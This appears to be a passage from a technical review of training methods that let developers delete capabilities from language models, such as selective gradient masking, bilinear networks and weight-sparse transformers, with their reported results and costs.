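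One experiment trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target for deletion. The researchers left some of the Spanish unlabelled to measure how much of it leaked into the weights that would not be deleted. In a model with 64 million weights, 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish taught those weights only as much as 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of that amount, would teach an ordinary model. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but the trend might not continue in larger models.

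A more realistic experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. An automatic classifier labelled the text, and biology made up 3.7% of it. The method reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer.

The researchers compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It also preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Using masking was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computation.

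It also resisted relearning well. In the comparison with RMU described earlier, the model with deleted weights took 350 steps to relearn biology, as many as the strictly filtered model and more than the weakly filtered one, which took 325. Damage to the model's general performance may explain part of this, because a model that starts out worse at everything has more to recover. In the later stages of retraining, it resisted relearning no better than a weakly filtered model that had started with the same general performance.

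These results are more convincing than the virology ones, but they measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can answer biology questions or help with a dangerous experiment. Deletion also can't stop a user from putting the missing information into the prompt. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that the method will be as vulnerable to this as data filtering is.

One advantage over filtering is that a single training run produces two models. A developer could offer the complete model to trusted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else.

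### Neurons that multiply

Another approach is to choose an architecture in which behaviours tend to separate without labels. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied bilinear networks in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. An ordinary ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs.

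Their main test uses a three-part input, *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. The network must output the sum of two terms, one that combines *x*<sub>1</sub> with *x*<sub>2</sub> by multiplication and one that combines *x*<sub>2</sub> with *x*<sub>3</sub>. The aim is to delete the first term and keep the second, although both depend on *x*<sub>2</sub>.

In the bilinear network, each active neuron contributed to only one of the terms, and many neurons did nothing. Most neurons in the ReLU network responded to all three parts of the input. The researchers then pruned the neurons that contributed most to the unwanted term. In the bilinear network, they could remove almost all of that term and keep over 90% of the performance on the other. In the ReLU network, pruning degraded both terms together.

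They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the function to be learned is a sum of independent components. Let *c* be the strength with which the network currently uses one of them, and *s* the strength that the training target requires. Under idealised conditions,

rate of change of *c* = −(*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>) × (*c* − *s*)

where *a* and *b* measure how closely the network's two sets of weights line up with that component. The strengths of the other components don't appear in the formula. If the owner changes *s* to zero for one component, training shrinks that component and leaves the rest alone. The argument assumes infinitely small training steps, squared error and small starting weights. It also concerns retraining, since a component can be spread over several neurons, so it doesn't guarantee that pruning neurons will work.

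The test heavily favours bilinear networks, because its two terms are exactly the kind of product a bilinear neuron computes. Nema and colleagues accept that the result may not carry over to tasks without such a clear algebraic structure. The pruning experiments on Llama and Mistral models already give some reason to doubt that it will. Those models use a related design, SwiGLU, in which neurons also multiply two signals, yet their skills were still entangled.

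### Language models with mostly zero weights

If most of a network's weights are zero, each neuron has only a few connections, which should make it harder for one behaviour to spread across the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained sparse language models at OpenAI. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

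They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few parts of the network as possible and fixed the activity of the rest at its average. The resulting subnetworks, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Each circuit was enough to perform its task, and removing it from the full model badly damaged performance on that task.

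Smaller circuits should be safer to delete, but the researchers measured only each circuit's own task, so the test doesn't show that the network could still do other tasks after a deletion.

One of the simplest circuits determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons detect the opening mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end. The circuit uses nine of these components' 41 connections to the rest of the network. Deleting the components would also cut the other 32, some of which may matter elsewhere. An owner could delete just the nine connections, but other tasks might depend on those too.

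The components for more complicated tasks had many more outside connections, and Gao and colleagues found that some still took part in other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. Knowing these roles could help an owner predict the side effects of a deletion. A weight with an understandable role can still have several uses, since any task that involves quoted text could rely on a weight that detects quotation marks.

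The main obstacle is that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To partly get around this, they trained a sparse model to mirror an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They did not delete anything from the ordinary model.

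### What the designs cost

| Design | What someone must fix before training | Labels needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PALL | The division into tasks | The task of every example, in training and in use | Each deletion slightly harms later tasks, and training took up to ten times as long |
| Selective gradient masking | The target and its weights | Some target text and some text to keep | 5% or 6% of training computation |
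| Bilinear network | The architecture | Examples of the target, when deleting | Unknown beyond small algebraic tasks |
| Weight-sparse model | The architecture | Examples of the target, when deleting | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Ordinary network, searched afterwards | Nothing | Examples of the target and of what to keep | More damage to related abilities, and often fast relearning |

Selective gradient masking seems to offer the best trade-off for a developer who knows before training what to remove. But developers discover many unwanted behaviours only after training. Labelling articles about biology is also much easier than labelling whatever text trains a model to agree with its users.

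Reserving weights also takes up more of the network as the number of targets grows. At one attention head per layer for each target, 32 targets would use up every head in the Wikipedia model. Larger models have more room, but the retained abilities still can't depend on weights that the owner may delete, so each added target leaves less of the network that those abilities can safely share.

For a single target with accurate labels, data filtering is simpler and needs no special training method. The case for selective gradient masking is strongest when the labels are poor, when filtering would throw away too much useful text, or when the developer also wants to keep a complete version of the model.
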